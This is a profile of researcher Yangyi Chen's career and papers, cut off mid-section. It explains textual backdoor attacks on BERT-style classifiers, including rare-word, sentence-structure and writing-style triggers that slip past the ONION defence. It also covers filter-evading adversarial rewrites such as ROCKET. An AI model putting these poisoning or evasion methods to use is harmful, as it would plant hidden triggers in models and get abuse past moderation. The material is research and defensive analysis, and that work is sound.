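# Yangyi Chen's research career: Tsinghua's NLP lab, a UIUC PhD with Heng Ji, and NVIDIA

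## Education, posts and the sources for them

Yangyi Chen is a machine-learning researcher at the chip company NVIDIA. Chen's personal homepage lists the post as research scientist but gives no start date. Chen first studied text classifiers, programs that sort sentences into categories such as positive and negative reviews, and how attackers can fool them. Chen then studied how well a language model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and later worked on models that take images as well as text and on agents that write software. Chen did nearly all of this work with others. Chen's own list has 32 papers and technical reports, 26 of them co-authored with at least one of Chen's two successive academic advisers, Zhiyuan Liu of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Heng Ji of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC).

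### Huazhong and Tsinghua

Chen studied software engineering at Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST) in Wuhan from 2018 to 2022 and earned a bachelor's degree. As an undergraduate, Chen was also a research intern at THUNLP, Tsinghua's natural language processing group, with Liu as adviser. This information comes from a mid-2024 version of Chen's homepage, which has no dates for the internship. Publication dates narrow the timing a little, since the earliest joint preprint on Chen's page in dblp, a large online computer science bibliography, dates from November 2020, during Chen's third year at HUST.

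The sources indicate that Chen was an intern at Tsinghua rather than a student there, though most of Chen's co-authors on the 2021 papers were at Tsinghua. *Textual Backdoor Attacks Can Be More Harmful via Two Simple Tricks* (Chen, Qi et al., 2021) lists two affiliations for Chen, HUST and the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology, while the other three authors are all listed under Tsinghua's computer science department. According to a footnote, Chen did the work during an internship at Tsinghua. Chen's homepage lists only HUST and UIUC under education.

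THUNLP dates from the 1970s, according to the group's own account on the website of WantWords, a reverse dictionary it maintains. Changning Huang was its first leader, and its early work was on processing Chinese text by computer. It now covers most of computational linguistics, as well as social computing. Its principal investigator is Maosong Sun, who has worked on language processing for more than thirty years. According to Academia Europaea's 2020 biography, *Maosong Sun*, his research includes splitting Chinese text into words, machine translation and a system that composes classical Chinese poetry. Liu, from a younger generation of the group, received a doctorate from Tsinghua in 2011, according to a biography from the university. It lists Liu's interests as language processing and large pre-trained models, and Liu's rank as associate professor, which may be out of date.

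Chen names Liu as the adviser, although Sun is listed last on many of Chen's early papers, the place that usually goes to the senior author in this field. The author lists are consistent with this, since Liu is on all twelve papers on Chen's list that have Sun as a co-author, and on two more without Sun. Fanchao Qi, also one of the developers of WantWords, may have mattered as much day to day. Chen thanks Qi for close collaboration and "great help" in the early stages. Chen and Qi are co-authors on six papers on the list, most of them about attacks on text classifiers and defences against those attacks.

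Some of Chen's undergraduate work came from outside Tsinghua. Chen wrote two papers on attacks with Wei Wei, whom the homepage also thanks, and neither Liu nor Sun co-wrote either.

### Illinois

Chen began a PhD in computer science at UIUC in 2022, with Ji as adviser. The Tsinghua collaboration continued for some time after the move. Liu and Ji are both co-authors on a calibration paper posted in November 2022 and on two robustness papers from 2023.

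Ji is a professor of computer science with a bachelor's and a master's in computational linguistics from Tsinghua and a doctorate from New York University. The *Heng Ji* profile from the Siebel School, UIUC's school of computing, lists Ji's main interests as information extraction across languages and media, and language and vision-language models that draw on stored knowledge. Information extraction means turning loose text into structured facts. For example, a program might extract from a news report that one company bought another on a certain day. Ji directs the Blender Lab, whose members work on doing this at scale when the facts are scattered across many documents, several languages, and images as well as text. These facts may repeat or contradict one another, and the system has to link them to what is already in a knowledge base. One of Chen's first papers at Illinois, on extracting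 structured knowledge from images, fits closely with the lab's work and is where Chen's publication list begins to shift from text to images.

Chen also worked with Hao Peng, who joined the faculty in 2023, a year after Chen arrived, according to the Siebel School's *Hao Peng* profile. Peng describes a current interest in making language models run more efficiently and in testing and improving their reasoning and factual accuracy. Peng co-authored five papers on Chen's list, including work on agents that use tools and on the design of vision-language models.

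Chen did internships in two summers of the PhD. The first was from May to August 2023 at SRI International, a nonprofit contract research institute, in New Jersey, where Chen was hosted by Karan Sikka, Michael Cogswell and Ajay Divakaran. All three co-authored two papers with Chen on vision-language models, posted that autumn. In May 2024 Chen began an applied scientist internship at Amazon in Palo Alto under Binxuan Huang, who is the second author of a paper with Chen on predicting the performance of large models. Chen's mid-2024 homepage lists the Amazon internship as current, so it gives no end date.

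The same homepage lists Chen as an area chair or action editor from June 2024 for ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, and for the reviewing system they share. Before that, Chen reviewed for them and for several machine-learning conferences.

### The doctorate and the move to NVIDIA

Chen's dissertation, *Scalable foundation models* (2025), is in UIUC's repository with an issue date of 3 December 2025. Ji chaired the committee, and the other members were Tong Zhang, Peng, Zhengyuan Yang and Wei Ping. The repository's record lists it as a PhD dissertation but doesn't include the date the degree was awarded. If that date is close to the issue date, the doctorate took a little over three years.

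Other documents help date Chen's move to NVIDIA. The mid-2024 homepage still describes Chen as a second-year PhD student. In December 2025 NVIDIA released *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on training reasoning models by Boxin Wang, Chankyu Lee and colleagues, with Chen among its twelve authors. Chen is listed seventh because the team ordered the names alphabetically by first name, and ten of the twelve, including Chen, are marked as equal technical contributors. The final author listed is Wei Ping, a name that also appears on the dissertation committee. That overlap makes it likely that Chen began working with the NVIDIA team before completing the degree, though it does not establish when the job started. The Blender Lab's online member list in April 2026 no longer included Chen, though it still included several of Chen's co-authors from the doctoral years.

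The dissertation's title matches a change in how Chen described the work over these years. An earlier short biography, on Underline's *Yangyi Chen* page for conference speakers, describes an interest in general-purpose models that follow instructions, including how they can acquire knowledge from the web and how to draw it out. By mid-2024 Chen's stated interest was "scalable approaches" to building large models, in both pre-training and post-training. Neither description mentions security, the subject of the earliest papers.

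### Counting the papers

Automatic bibliographies confuse different researchers named Yangyi Chen. On 19 August 2024, the dblp page for the name listed 27 conference papers, 5 journal articles and 24 preprints. The oldest are from 2011, seven years before Chen started at HUST, and are about privacy in human genome data and secure computing on mixed public and private clouds. Later entries cover the security of cloud hosting (2015), the detection of free radio spectrum (2019) and job scheduling in very large computer clusters (2019). A 2021 paper on allocating radio spectrum is harder to spot as an error because it falls among Chen's real publications of that year, but its co-authors appear nowhere else in Chen's work, and Chen does not list it.

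Without these, 19 of the conference papers and one journal article remain. The preprints all look like Chen's, but most are earlier versions of papers that dblp also counts in their published form. The raw total of 56 records is therefore much higher than Chen's actual output at that date, and any citation count based on the same mix of records will be wrong too.

Chen's own list is the safer guide, although it is incomplete. It leaves out at least two 2023 papers that are clearly Chen's, one co-authored with Ji on models that estimate their own reliability and one co-authored with Peng on how models respond to questions they cannot answer. Underline's speaker page has fifteen conference presentations, all of which are also on Chen's list.

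Yangyi Chen can also be confused with Yang Chen, another research scientist at NVIDIA, who received a doctorate from Georgia Tech in 2024 and appears directly before Yangyi Chen in the author list of NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* report. Citations that shorten first names to initials list both as "Y. Chen".

Chen's publication list has eleven items with Chen named first, and six of those are marked as equal contributions with at least one other person. Several other papers have the same mark but list someone else first, which is one reason to credit the results to teams.

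### The main ideas in the research

Most of the early papers concern pre-trained language models, which developers first train on large amounts of general text and then adapt to a particular task with a much smaller set of labelled examples. In the 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues adapted a typical one, Google's BERT, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it the same way. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "a warm and funny film" as positive. An attacker changes "funny" to "funnny", and the classifier now labels the phrase negative, though a person would barely notice the typo. The attacker has found a weakness that was already in the model.

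A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker usually poisons the training data by adding the trigger to some of the examples and giving them the label the attacker wants. With labelled reviews, for example, the attacker might insert a meaningless token such as "cf" into some of them and label them all "positive", whatever the reviewer thought. A model trained on the mixture learns to classify ordinary reviews properly, but it also learns that "cf" means "positive". An owner who tests it on ordinary reviews sees nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that such attacks are practical because most users can't afford to train large models themselves, so they download models and datasets from strangers.

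Researchers evaluate a backdoor by the model's accuracy on clean inputs, which should stay high if the backdoor is to go unnoticed, and by the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the attacker's intended answer. Chen and colleagues measure the success rate by adding the trigger only to test sentences whose true label differs from the attacker's. Otherwise, if the attacker's label were "positive", a review that was already positive would count as a success even if the trigger had no effect.

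A stray "cf" is easy to catch, because it makes the text unnatural. Perplexity puts a number on this: it measures how unexpected a language model finds a text, and a higher value means less natural text. For a text of N words it is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word in view of the words before it. If every word had a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity would be 10. A meaningless token gets a tiny probability and pushes the figure up, so a defender can look for words whose removal brings it down sharply. Attackers can respond with triggers that leave the sentence fluent, such as a rare grammatical structure or a particular style of writing, and the THUNLP team worked on both sides of that contest.

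Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model answers a hundred questions with 80% confidence, it is well calibrated at that level when about eighty answers are correct, and overconfident when only sixty are. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a model that is right half the time is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is 50%, while a strong model with 99% confidence in every answer may not be.

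A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a kitchen table with three cups on it and the question "How many cups are there?", it should reply "three". Chou's University of British Columbia thesis, *Vision and language*, lists visual search and virtual assistants among the uses. Such a model can misread the picture, or read it correctly and then reason badly, and one cannot tell which happened from a wrong answer alone.

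Post-training comes after pre-training and shapes how a model behaves. A model fresh from pre-training may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so developers can train it on many questions paired with good answers. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, its result is scored, and training strengthens whatever led to success. For a programming task, the score can simply be whether the code passes its tests.

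## Attack and defence experiments on text classifiers

### Fanchao Qi's part in the early papers

Fanchao Qi, of Tsinghua's computer science department, is first author on four 2021 papers with Chen. One presents the defence ONION, two study attacks, and the fourth, which is unrelated to security, is about using dictionaries to build databases of sememes, the smallest units of meaning in a language ("human" and "young" might be two of the sememes in "child"). On two later papers, *Two Simple Tricks* and a 2022 paper on more realistic attacks, Chen is first author and Qi is a co-author.

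Qi's personal website has a page on *OpenAttack*, an open-source toolkit of 14 methods for attacking text models, which researchers can use to compare the attacks or measure how well a model resists them. Qi moved away from this subject after 2022. The ACL Anthology's *Fanchao Qi* page, which lists Qi's papers at language-processing conferences, has none on backdoors after that year. Many of the recent papers, often written with Maosong Sun, are about language models that make things up. A 2026 paper introduces FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks whether an answer is faithful to its source text and outperforms the much larger GPT-5.2 on a set of 12 tasks. Another is about training a planner for agents that carry out long tasks.

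### ONION

In *ONION*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence for people who use a classifier that someone else has trained. An earlier defence, BKI, searches the training data for suspicious words and discards the examples that contain them, so it cannot help users who download a finished model and never see the data. ONION cleans each sentence before the classifier processes it, without changing the model.

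ONION first uses GPT-2, a general language model, to compute the perplexity of the whole sentence, p₀. It then removes the first word, computes the perplexity of what is left, puts the word back and does the same for every other word. The suspicion score of word i is the fall in perplexity when that word is missing:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. Suppose an attacker submits "The cast is cf dreadful" to a film-review classifier in which "cf" triggers the answer "positive". In the numbers below, which are invented for illustration, the whole sentence has a perplexity of 420.

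| Word removed | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 450 | −30 |
| cast | 510 | −90 |
| is | 470 | −50 |
| cf | 80 | 340 |
| dreadful | 400 | 20 |

With a threshold of 50, the defence removes only "cf", and the classifier labels "The cast is dreadful" as negative. With a threshold of 0, the defence also removes "dreadful", and nothing left in the sentence indicates the reviewer's opinion. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend testing thresholds on ordinary sentences and choosing the lowest one that doesn't harm accuracy. They suggest 0 if the user has no such sentences.

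The scores of trigger words and normal words overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. In one of the paper's examples the trigger "mb" scores 86.88, while in another the normal word "soccer" scores 86.90. Most of the words ONION deletes by mistake are rare, because language models assign rare words low probability wherever they occur.

The team tested ONION on BERT and on a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. They used film reviews (9,612 sentences), tweets that might be offensive (14,102) and news items on four topics (30,399). Four of the five attacks used inserted words as triggers, some rare and some common, and the fifth used a fixed sentence. The team also tested versions of BERT that had received further training on clean data after the attack, which a careful user might do to try to remove the backdoor. The backdoor mostly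 remained, and the rare-word attack on film reviews still succeeded 99.89% of the time.

On average, ONION cut the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean text by 0.99 points. On film reviews with BERT, it cut the success rate of the rare-word attack from 100% to about 40%. Setting the threshold to 0 lowered that to about 16%, but clean accuracy on film reviews then fell by 2.15 points on average. In a separate comparison on film reviews, where the user does have the training data, BKI cut attack success by an average of 16 points, compared with 44 for ONION.

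Most of the remaining failures occurred where ONION missed the trigger. Of 912 film-review sentences containing a rare-word trigger, ONION deleted the trigger from 690 and missed it in 222. The attack succeeded on all 222, however many other words ONION had removed. The classifier still gave the attacker's label to 18% of the 690. Some of those were probably ordinary mistakes, because it also mislabels about 9% of clean sentences.

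Qi and colleagues are a little too relaxed about words ONION deletes by mistake. They see no correlation between the number of deletions and accuracy, but the classifier clearly did better on untouched sentences. ONION left 71% of clean film reviews untouched, and the classifier got 90% of those right, compared with 83% where ONION had removed one word and 80% where it had removed two. The deletions needn't be the cause, since sentences with rare words may be harder to classify.

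Results against a fixed sentence are less consistent. In three papers Qi and Chen co-wrote, this attack on BERT with film reviews still succeeds 76%, 81% and 31% of the time after ONION is applied. The model and the type of trigger are the same, so the other settings evidently matter a great deal. Another team found in *RAP* (2021) that ONION works well against rare words but fails when the trigger is a natural sentence, because the perplexity hardly changes and no single word stands out.

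### Sentence structure and style as triggers

The next two studies from Qi and Chen's group show how an attacker can bypass ONION. In both, the trigger is a property of the whole sentence, so there is no extra word for ONION to delete.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used a grammatical structure as the trigger. For example, a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause can have the same meaning as one that doesn't, and all its words can be normal. They compared this with inserted triggers on the same classifiers. The results for BERT on film reviews are below. Without a backdoor, BERT scored 92.20% on clean text.

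| Trigger | Attack success | Attack success with ONION | Accuracy on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 40.30% | 90.88% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 81.31% | 90.82% |
| Sentence structure | 98.18% | 98.02% | 90.93% |

The pattern was similar for offensive tweets and news. Across all models and datasets, ONION reduced the structural trigger's success rate by less than 1.2 points on average.

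Ordinary film reviews had an average perplexity of 224 under GPT-2, compared with 302 for reviews with an inserted word and 187 for those with the structural trigger. Lower perplexity indicates more natural text, so a defence that looks for unnatural text misses the structural trigger.

People were no better at spotting the structural trigger. Annotators looked at 40 poisoned sentences mixed with 160 normal ones and marked those they thought a machine had altered. The team scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of poisoned sentences they caught with how often their suspicions were right. They scored 72.50 for inserted words but only 9.90 for the structural trigger.

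Qi and colleagues tested two defences that rewrite every incoming sentence. Translating film reviews into Chinese and back only reduced the attack's success rate on BERT to 91.64%. Rewriting each review in a common sentence structure reduced it to 61.97%, but this defence was designed with the attack in mind, and it lowered accuracy on clean text by almost 12 points. The team concluded that neither defence was practical.

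The second study, *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021), used writing style as the trigger. It tried five styles, including those of the Bible, Shakespeare and tweets, and tested BERT and two smaller related models on film reviews, hate speech and news. With the style that each model recognised best, the attack succeeded between 90% and 98% of the time, and the ONION defence lowered this by only 0.83 points on average. Style triggers reduced accuracy on clean text slightly more than structure triggers did. BERT's accuracy on clean film reviews fell from 91.71% to 88.58%, which a user might notice if they knew what accuracy to expect.

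These success rates depended on favourable conditions for the attacker. The structural attack, for instance, altered at least a fifth of the training examples. When Chen and colleagues let the attacker alter only 1% of the examples in *Two Simple Tricks*, the attack's success rate on BERT fell from 98% to 52%. A small change to the training raised it back to 90%.

Attackers can also target the pre-trained model before anyone adapts it. Lei Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that triggers planted at that stage could control classifiers that users later built by prompting, a method that needs only a few labelled examples.

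### Adversarial examples

The style study also tested adversarial examples. Changing the style of film reviews fooled all three models more than 90% of the time, compared with 31% to 59% for hate speech. Qi and colleagues suggest that the hate speech rate was lower because abusive words reveal the label and are hard to paraphrase.

However, the figure for film reviews overstates the danger. Annotators checked 200 of the successful rewrites and judged that only 49.5% still expressed the same sentiment. For the rest, the classifier's new answer may have been correct. If that sample is typical, fewer than half of the attempts on film reviews were real successes. Two older methods of rewriting sentences scored even lower in the same check, at 43% and 3%.

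Chen's two early HUST papers with Wei Wei are also about adversarial examples. Chen and Jin Su are joint first authors of the first, *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning* (2021). In the second, Lifan Yuan, Yichi Zhang, Chen and Wei (2023) adapted attacks from image recognition to text, which is difficult because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. The attack also worked on models whose internals the attacker could not see.

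### Removing a backdoor from the model

ONION leaves the backdoor in the model, so it has to catch the trigger every time. Removing the backdoor is more thorough. *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) does this for backdoors that an attacker plants in a pre-trained model before users adapt it. These backdoors are especially worrying because one poisoned model can pass its backdoor on to every classifier built from it, whatever the task. Biru Zhu of Tsinghua's School of Software and Ganqu Cui were joint first authors, and Chen, by then at UIUC, was the third author.

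Their method resumes pre-training with a regularisation term added to the objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimise. This term penalises the internal behaviour that the backdoor depends on, while the rest of the objective preserves the model's general grasp of language. The user needs only a small amount of unlabelled plain text, unrelated to the eventual task.

This cut the average attack success rate on a backdoored BERT from 99.88% to 8.10% across three datasets. Even complete removal would not bring the rate to zero, since a clean classifier sometimes gives the attacker's preferred label by mistake.

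That is a much larger reduction than ONION's 56 points, but the two defences were tested against different attacks, so the numbers don't show which is better. Removal requires access to the model's parameters and enough computing power to train it. ONION needs neither, so it can protect someone who only sends sentences to a company's classifier over the internet.

### Weaknesses in the evaluations

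In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), Cui, Yuan and colleagues identified two problems with how researchers had tested backdoors. Chen, Liu and Sun were co-authors, and the criticism covers some of their own earlier experiments.

One problem is that studies ignored the differences between real situations. An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset has no control over how other people train on it, while an attacker who publishes a finished model controls everything up to its release. Cui and colleagues argue that each case has its own constraints and needs its own tests. For example, the main results of the style study apply only to an attacker who publishes a model, because the team altered the training procedure as well as the data. The altered procedure made little difference in this case, as the success rate on BERT with film reviews was 94.70% with it and 92.16%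 when the team altered only the data.

The other problem is that the usual measures focus on whether the attack changes the model's answer. A poisoned sentence can get a perfect score even if it is obviously odd or its meaning has changed. The two 2021 attack studies had already addressed oddness, since both measured fluency and asked people to look for poisoned sentences. But neither had people check whether the poisoned test sentences kept their meaning. If a rewrite accidentally turned a bad review into a good one, the classifier would correctly answer "positive", and the experiment would count that as a successful attack.

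It is hard to tell how much this inflated the results. Half of the adversarial examples checked had changed their meaning, which is cause for concern but probably overstates the problem. The sample included only examples that had changed a model's answer, and a rewrite that changes the meaning is more likely to do that.

### Evidence from larger models

All of these experiments used models that are small by current standards. BERT has 110 million parameters, and the classifiers chose between two or four labels. Later work on large language models shows that at least some of the findings still apply.

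ONION's weakness is one of them. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested it against several backdoor attacks on large language models, again using GPT-2 to compute perplexity. On news topics, ONION cut the success rate of one attack, CBA, to between 26% and 50%, depending on the model, but Sleeper still succeeded 100% of the time and Paraesthesia at least 98%. Results on a second dataset were similar. So ONION can still be useful against some attacks on large models, but a user who doesn't know which attack to expect can't rely on it.

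The finding that ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor has also held up. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) inserted backdoors into six language models through continued pre-training, then trained variants to remove them. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models' scores stayed within half a point of the checkpoints they started from. The small drop also appeared in control models, so it came from the extra training, not the backdoors. The result is mildly encouraging for the approach of Zhu and colleagues, since it suggests that retraining can remove a backdoor from a large model without much damage to its general abilities.

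The classifier experiments are a poor guide to how much data an attacker would need to poison. Anyone who publishes a dataset of a few thousand labelled film reviews can easily alter a fifth of them, but nobody could alter a fifth of a large model's pre-training text. The 1% poisoning rate in *Two Simple Tricks* is more realistic but still far too high, and results from fine-tuning a small classifier can't simply be scaled up to pre-training.

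Experiments on classifiers also can't show how much harm a backdoor would do in a system that writes code or takes actions. With a classifier, the worst outcome is a wrong label, and a successful attack is obvious. Success is harder to define for free text. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* scores the models' written answers by their similarity to a reference text and keeps those scores separate from the classification results.

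In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues suggested that stronger models might be *more* vulnerable, because they are better at learning subtle features such as sentence structure. In their experiment, BERT recognised the structural trigger 97% of the time and the BiLSTM only 78%, and the attack on film reviews worked better on BERT (98% against 93%). I would not put much weight on this, because it rests on two types of model and one dataset. The high success rates on large models in 2026 are compatible with the prediction, but rates on small models were already close to 100%, so a trend would be hard to see.

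## Benchmarks and controlled tests of robustness and calibration

The 2022 backdoor benchmark was part of a wider change in Chen's work. Most of the earlier papers had proposed an attack or a defence and reported how often it worked. Around the time of the move to UIUC, Chen and various co-authors began to ask whether researchers were measuring the right things. They posted two papers on this in October 2022, one about what attackers want and one about how a model's confidence changes during training. The change was gradual, and Chen did the work for the first paper during the Tsinghua internship.

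### Ganqu Cui and Lifan Yuan

Two of Chen's most frequent co-authors in this period were Ganqu Cui and Lifan Yuan. Cui was a doctoral student at THUNLP under Zhiyuan Liu. Yuan was at HUST, as Chen had been, and also worked with Liu's group. Chen's publication list has nine papers with Cui and ten with Yuan, including six with both. Cui and Yuan jointly led one of those six, the backdoor benchmark. Yuan also co-wrote three of Chen's later papers on agents and tools, while the papers with Cui cover only robustness, calibration and the detection of machine-written text.

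Both have since moved towards reinforcement learning. Cui finished the doctorate in July 2024 and joined Shanghai AI Laboratory as a research scientist. Several of Cui's later papers are about rewarding a model for individual reasoning steps. The ACL Anthology's *Ganqu Cui* page also lists a 2026 paper on V-GameGym, which tests how well models program visual games. Yuan began a PhD at UIUC in autumn 2024 under Hao Peng. In November 2025 Yuan and colleagues proposed a form of reinforcement learning in which the training problems adapt to the model as it improves.

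### What attackers want

Researchers had long assumed that a good attack on a text classifier should be hard to notice. According to the 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a practical attack must be imperceptible and preserve grammar and meaning, because people and grammar checkers easily spot misspelled words.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, rejected this standard for security research. They pointed out that researchers use adversarial examples to expose security problems, evaluate models, explain models' decisions and create extra training data. Small, natural-looking changes make sense for training data, but someone who wants to post abuse only needs to get it past the filter in a form that readers will understand, even if they notice the odd spelling.

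In one of their examples, PWWS, a synonym-based attack, changed "place" to "topographic" and "toaster" to "wassailer" in an abusive sentence, which left it close to nonsense. A real attacker would more likely put a space in the middle of the swear word and add "peace peace peace" to the end of the sentence.

The team also considered many published attacks unrealistic because they use the classifier's confidence scores, while someone posting on a website sees only whether the message was accepted. Many also need hundreds of tries per message, or a second language model to do the rewriting. Most researchers had tested their attacks on tasks such as film reviews, where nobody has much reason to attack. The team's survey of these studies includes Chen's 2021 attack with Jin Su and Wei Wei.

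To give researchers better tests, they assembled Advbench, a collection of ten existing datasets for five tasks: detecting unreliable news, fake reviews, toxic comments, spam and leaks of sensitive information. (The better-known AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023, is a different dataset. It contains harmful requests for testing whether chatbots will comply.)

They also wrote a deliberately simple attack called ROCKET. It pads the message with harmless words, then inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters at random in words selected from the message, until the message passes the filter or the attack reaches a limit. The table compares ROCKET with three earlier attacks on a BERT filter for hateful and offensive tweets. Annotators scored how well the altered messages kept their abusive meaning, up to a maximum of 2, and these scores also cover a second set of toxic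 comments.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries to the filter | Meaning kept (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS (synonyms) | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack (words suggested by BERT) | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug (character changes, stronger setting) | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

ROCKET's advantage is its combined performance on the three measures. It had the highest success rate on only four of the ten datasets, and BERT-Attack beat it on five. But BERT-Attack needed far more queries, and on the tasks that annotators checked, it usually destroyed the message it was supposed to deliver. No attack succeeded more than 6.5% of the time on either of the two spam datasets.

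The team also tried a defence that replaces suspiciously rare words with common ones. On the tweets, it restored 88% of the successful PWWS examples but only 13% of ROCKET's. The gap is understandable, since the defence was designed to catch substituted words and ROCKET mostly changes characters.

The case against subtlety is convincing for a platform whose only protection is a single classifier, but weaker where there are other checks. On toxic comments, ROCKET adds 180 copies of "peace", although the tweets average only about 14 words. A human moderator would notice that at once, and a simple rule that counts repeated words would catch it. The older standard of subtlety was a rough way to allow for such checks. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, so they keep fluency as a secondary goal. It might be better to require attacks to get past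 whatever checks the target actually uses. The experiments can't settle how much this matters, because BERT was the only model Chen and colleagues attacked.

The older standard also survived the criticism. A year later, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still treated imperceptibility as a necessary condition. Convenience may be part of the reason. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* points out that a short equation can define an attack that makes small changes, and that a researcher can train one without knowing the subject matter.

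### RobTest and unfamiliar data

Chen, Hongcheng Gao and Cui then jointly led work on the second purpose, evaluating models. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (2023) introduced RobTest, a toolkit that tests a classifier with eight kinds of change, from typos to new sentence structures, at increasing strength. It reports both the average result and the worst case, which counts a sentence as correct only if the model classifies every altered version correctly. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, classified 95.3% of unaltered film reviews correctly. With the lightest typos, its score fell to 90.1% on average and 35.5% in the worst case. An attacker with time to try a hundred typos would therefore usually succeed, even though an ordinary user would hardly notice a problem.

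Yuan led a study of a different weakness, poor performance on unaltered text from a source unlike the training data, such as when a model trained on product reviews has to classify tweets. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the usual tests of this weakness were too easy and built a harder set, BOSS, covering five tasks. On unfamiliar data, large language models that saw a few examples in the prompt did better than small models trained for the task, though both had difficulty. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, credits Yuan and colleagues for one of its standard measures, the gap between a model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar data.

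Large language models still score significantly lower when researchers paraphrase the questions in standard benchmarks, according to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). The models' rankings stay fairly stable, so the benchmarks remain useful for comparing models, but they overstate how well each model handles ordinary variation in wording.

### Measuring calibration

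The other October 2022 paper was about whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong. Chen and Yuan were joint first authors, with Cui among the co-authors. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, used a common measure called expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

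ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and acc(b) and conf(b) are that group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 95% and it gets 85% right, a gap of 10 points. On the other 40 its average confidence is 70% and it gets 65% right, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. In the study, the team used 100 groups of equal size.

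A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of zero. One of the team's experiments on food reviews came very close to this. A small network that estimated a classifier's reliability gave correct answers 90.41% confidence on average and wrong ones 90.39%. The classifier's accuracy was 91%, so the ECE was only 1.71 points.

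The team therefore also reported average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. These numbers are useful for deciding which answers to trust, but Chen and colleagues go too far in treating high confidence in wrong answers as miscalibration in itself. The model in the example that always reports 90% is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence in wrong answers is high.

### Confidence during training

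The team tested how six factors affected calibration: dataset difficulty, the number of training examples, the number of training steps, the number of trainable parameters, model size and whether the model was pre-trained. They used RoBERTa and T5, which treats every task as text generation, to classify film reviews, sort news and questions by topic, and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

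All six factors affect how closely a model fits its training data, and the results followed a similar pattern. At first, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. Later, accuracy levels off but confidence keeps rising, so ECE grows. Confidence rises for wrong answers as well as right ones. One exception was T5, whose confidence first fell as the team added examples to a very small training set. The team concluded that models do not learn to be calibrated during training.

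A model can be confident even when no answer makes sense. After training on film reviews, T5 had an average confidence of 84% in its predictions on strings of random words, and RoBERTa had 96%.

These results partly contradict two accepted conclusions. One was that larger models are better calibrated. Chen and colleagues found this pattern on film reviews and sentence pairs, where larger versions of T5 were also more accurate. When the models classified questions by topic, accuracy had stopped improving, so extra size mainly added confidence and ECE rose. They argue that earlier researchers missed this because they used BIG-bench, whose tasks were so hard that larger models could still improve. Researchers did not all agree that larger models were better calibrated. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Dan and Roth in which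 smaller models were more reliable.

The second conclusion was that pre-training improves calibration. The team found that pre-training lowered ECE on the two easier datasets, film reviews and news, but had almost no benefit on the two harder ones. Larger model size and pre-training both consistently increased confidence in wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues also questioned the finding in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) that pre-trained models are well calibrated on data like their training data. They say this may only reflect high accuracy, because a model that is confident about everything looks calibrated as long as it is nearly always right. Testing on unfamiliar data usually exposes the problem, but this depends on how hard the new data is. When they trained RoBERTa on a difficult set of reviews, its ECE was 17.10 points on that set and fell to 12.48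 and 9.30 on two easier sets.

### Training a model to judge answers

The second half of the study compared ways of correcting overconfidence. Some methods adjust the confidence with a fixed rule. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. Others, which the team calls learnable methods, train a model to predict whether an answer is correct.

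To do this, the team ran a trained classifier on held-out examples and recorded which answers were right. They then gave a model each example with the classifier's answer and trained it to respond "True" or "False". The probability of "True" becomes the confidence. The model that judges the answers can be the classifier itself or a separate one. These are the results for T5 on food reviews, in per cent, with ECE in points:

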